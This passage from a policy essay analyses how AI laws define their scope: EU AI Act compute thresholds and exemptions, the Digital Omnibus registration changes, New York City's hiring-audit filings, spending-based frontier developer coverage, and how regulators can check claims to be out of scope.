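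The procedure has two weaknesses. First, a developer that understates its compute never files anything, so the Commission has to find the model by other means. Second, the public can't see successful rebuttals. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, but the list leaves out both models whose developers' rebuttals succeeded and models whose developers never notified the Commission. Developers file notifications through a confidential platform, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Publishing a one-line entry for each accepted rebuttal would fix the second weakness without revealing trade secrets.

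An internal Commission document described by Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, listed rules on the designation criteria among the work that could wait. The Commission can still use the criteria already in the annex, but developers below the threshold will find it harder to predict when it might.

### Putting exemptions on the record

The AI Act normally treats software used in sensitive areas such as recruitment as high-risk, but it exempts a system that poses no significant risk of harm, including by "not materially influencing the outcome of decision making." Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, lists four grounds for the exemption. A system can qualify if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already finished, looks for patterns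 in past decisions without replacing the human assessment, or does preparatory work for an assessment.

A provider that relies on one of these grounds must document its assessment before selling the system, register the system in an EU database, and give the assessment to national authorities on request. The provider still classifies its own product, but it creates a record that others can later use against it.

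Two features make the exemption harder to abuse than New York's three-part test. First, a system that profiles people can never qualify. Software that ranks résumés almost certainly profiles applicants, so its provider couldn't call the ranking "preparatory" just because a recruiter makes the final choice. Second, the exemption depends mainly on what the provider intends the system to do, so a product's status doesn't change from one employer to the next. The drawback is that a customer may rely on a tool much more heavily than the provider intended.

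In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, kept the registration duty but shortened the entry:

| What the provider registers | Original Act | Since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Its name and contact details | Yes | Yes |
| The product, its purpose and whether it is on the market | Yes | Yes |
| Which ground for exemption it relies on | Yes | Yes |
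| A short summary of its reasons | Yes | No |
| The countries where the system is available | Yes | No |

Legislators wanted to cut compliance costs, and they wrote that registration itself remains crucial for public accountability. The saving looks small, since a provider has to write the full assessment anyway and summarizing it would take little extra work. The public loses more, because a watchdog group can now see that a vendor claims to do only preparatory work but can't see the vendor's reasons. Authorities can still get those reasons, but they need some cause to ask.

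The register can also miss systems entirely, and no summary would fix that. A provider registers only if it accepts that its product is an AI system and falls within one of the sensitive areas. A vendor might decide that its hand-written scoring formula isn't AI, or describe a program that rates employees as "workflow analytics," and register nothing. Outsiders couldn't tell what the missing entry meant, just as they can't with a missing audit in New York.

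Nobody knows yet how providers will use the exemption, because the high-risk rules for these areas don't apply until December 2, 2027. The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines with practical examples by February 2, 2026, but Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* describes the classification guidelines as still a draft in July 2026.

### Filing audits in one place and one format

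Regulators also need filings that people can find and compare. After a long search for New York's bias audits, Gerchick and colleagues made ten recommendations for future audit laws. Under these, employers would send each audit to the enforcement agency, which would publish them all on one website. Employers would also post audits on their own sites at a standard address and keep the old ones available. The researchers had seen employers and auditors replace the previous year's audit with the new one at the same address. One report disappeared before they had properly saved it, so they had to drop it from their data.

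A standard format would catch other problems. The city already requires employers to give the date they first used a tool, but the team couldn't find that date in 86% of audits. In 54%, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which the city's formula shouldn't allow. An online form could reject a blank date or an impossible ratio at almost no cost.

Each filing would also identify the tool and its version. Without a version number, a reader can't tell whether a better ratio in the second year came from a change in the software or in the applicants. The team also found that several audits of tools from the vendor HireVue, posted by different employers, seemed to report the same analysis. These "silent duplicates" may be legal, since the city lets employers pool data, but job applicants have no way to spot them.

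For scope, the most useful recommendation is to require employers to register an audit before they use a covered tool. The agency could then look for a simple violation, a covered tool with no registered audit. But an employer that considers its tool exempt would still register nothing. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that making the definition broad enough is a separate problem, and that even all ten recommendations would probably not be sufficient.

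Legislators could close much of this gap by combining a register with the EU's recorded exemptions. Every employer that uses software to score or rank applicants would file either an audit or a short statement of why it doesn't need one. Suppose 1,000 employers in a city use such software and 50 now post audits. Under the combined rule, perhaps 700 of the other 950 would claim an exemption and 250 would ignore the law. The agency could check a sample of the 700 claims and find many of the 250 by comparing vendors' customer lists with the register.

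The duty to file would need its own scope clause, and employers could argue about what "score or rank" means. But a contract or product manual can usually settle that dispute, whereas nobody can look up how much weight a recruiter gives a score. The main burden is filing 700 short forms. Richardson similarly pairs a broad definition for inventories with a narrow one for audits.

### Covering the company instead of the model

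In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose a larger change for frontier AI, in which the law would cover large developers as companies, whatever models they build. Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration.

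Their case against counting compute rests partly on how many questions legislators would have to answer to define it precisely. If a training run fails and restarts from an earlier saved version, does the repeated work count twice? If a model keeps learning after release, does all its work for customers count as training? If a covered model invents a more efficient design, and the developer uses it to train a new model below the threshold, is the new model covered? Legislators could answer each of these, but different states might answer differently, and the answers would need frequent revision. A company's spending changes more slowly than its training methods, so a definition based on spending would need revising less often.

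Ball and Ramakrishnan also object to capability triggers, because a company that owes duties only once it finds a dangerous ability has a reason not to look for one. A rule that covers the company itself removes that incentive, at least for coverage.

Company-level duties could also reach risks that aren't tied to any one model. A developer might let a foreign government steal an important training method, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. These duties could also include disclosures at regular intervals instead of with each "new" model. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without its usual safety report on the ground that it wasn't a frontier model, but a regular reporting duty would have applied regardless of that label.

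The proposal's sample clause counts only research aimed at broad abilities "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition," so it again relies on the comparison with people that has caused trouble in other definitions. That may matter little for companies that openly pursue such systems. Accounting could be a bigger problem. Suppose a company spends $900 million on qualifying research and another $600 million on chips that it uses for both research and customers. The company is covered if half of the chip spending counts, which brings the total to $1.2 billion, but not if only a tenth counts, which brings it to $960 million.

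Ball and Ramakrishnan answer two objections. The first is that a company could split its research among subsidiaries to keep each below the threshold. They reply that banking, labor and bankruptcy law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious among the handful of firms at the frontier. Their reply is persuasive, and California's SB 53 already adds up the revenue of companies under common control.

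The second objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to models well behind the frontier, built by companies that spend far less than $1 billion. They concede that they have no very good answer. They argue that the largest developers would still need special rules, which is probably true, but their sample clause would still miss some dangerous models, as compute thresholds do. A laboratory that spent $300 million on an unusually efficient, dangerous model would fall outside the clause. SB 53 wouldn't cover the laboratory either if it stayed below 10^26 operations, although the EU could still designate its model.

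A spending test improves on SB 53's revenue test for a laboratory that has $2 billion from investors and no sales. The sample clause would cover such a laboratory as soon as it planned to spend more than $1 billion on research in a year.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also describe a hybrid in which a single model above 10^26 operations would bring all of a company's risky activities under the law. SB 53 already works partly this way. Lawfare describes another company-level design, a self-regulatory organization whose rules would legally bind all frontier developers. Executive branch officials are considering such a body. It would still need a definition of "frontier developer" to determine who must join.

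### Revising thresholds on a schedule

The California Department of Technology reviews SB 53's definitions each year but can only recommend changes, and its first recommendations aren't due until January 1, 2027. If the legislature acted on them that year, the new definitions would normally take effect at the start of 2028. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, the compute needed to train a model with a given ability would fall by two-thirds between those two dates.

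The EU has a faster procedure. The Commission can change the threshold itself, and the change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, objects within three months. Either body can extend that period to six months. At the same rate of progress, the compute needed for a given ability would fall by about 24% in three months and 42% in six. The Commission received this power for five years from August 2024. The power renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects, and either can revoke it at any time.

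So far, the faster procedure hasn't changed the threshold. The Commission's preparation includes six expert reports on classifying general-purpose models, one of them about compute thresholds (European Commission, 2025). *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that experts and EU governments had urged an update by April 2026. It adds that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the coming months, but that the Commission hadn't committed to changing it.

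The EU's experience suggests that giving officials the power to revise a threshold isn't enough, though the Commission may have good reasons to hesitate to use it. Experts disagree about whether the number should go up or down, and a developer that planned a training run around the old threshold could find itself covered halfway through. California's yearly duty is better in one respect, because the department has to take a position even if it recommends no change. The best design would probably combine a yearly published decision with the power to put it into effect.

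A legislature can also bar an agency from weakening protection when it revises a law's scope. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission may add grounds for the high-risk exemption if it has concrete evidence that more systems are harmless, and it must delete a ground if necessary to maintain protection. Neither change may reduce the overall level of protection. New York City's hiring law put no comparable limit on the city's consumer department when it defined "substantially assist." But "overall level of protection" is vague, and a cautious Commission might leave harmless software covered to avoid a lawsuit.

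Computing done after training needs separate controls, because a training threshold can't count it, even if revised. Ansari examined 20 ways to monitor, verify or control models in use and found that 15 could build on technology already in commercial production, assuming the company running the model cooperates.

### Checking a claim to be out of scope

Requiring companies to file exemption claims does little to deter false ones if nobody checks them. Suppose that following a law costs a company €400,000 a year and the fine for a false claim is €5 million. If inspectors check one claim in 20 each year and always detect a false one, a cheating company pays an average of €250,000 a year in fines, which is less than the cost of complying. If they check one in ten, the average rises to €500,000, and complying becomes cheaper. An agency that waits for complaints may check almost no claims.

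Inspectors need different kinds of access for different claims:

| The company's claim | What an inspector would need |
|---|---|
| The model used too little compute | Chip and cloud records for every training run |
| The model passed the threshold but poses no systemic risk | The developer's test results and the model itself |
| The hiring tool only does preparatory work | The vendor's assessment and records of how customers use the tool |
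| The company spends too little on AI research | Accounts for the company and its affiliates |

The Commission's AI Office can now pursue the first two. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), since August 2, 2026 it has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, get access to the models to evaluate them, and require corrective measures. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for a company with €10 billion in turnover is €300 million, while a New York employer that goes a full year without a required audit risks about half a million dollars.

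For the third claim, national authorities can demand the vendor's assessment, but it describes what the vendor intended. The vendor's customers hold the records that show whether recruiters ever look past the top of a ranking. The 2026 changes also strengthened the AI Office's role for systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and the office's powers include on-site inspections. If a national authority asks the office to act on such a system, it should say within four months whether it will and explain any refusal.

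Companies often resist inspection by citing trade secrets, as New York's vendors did in 2017. As a partial answer, Gerchick and colleagues suggest giving auditors a remote connection that lets them run any test on a system without seeing its internal parameters. This would show how a tool scores people, but inspectors would still need records to learn how much compute went into a model or how far recruiters rely on a score.

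Enforcers would also need expertise. New York's consumer department had no AI expertise and received no new money for the hiring law. The Digital Omnibus says the Commission should give the AI Office enough staff, including permanent technical experts, but it leaves the amount to the EU's ordinary budget process.
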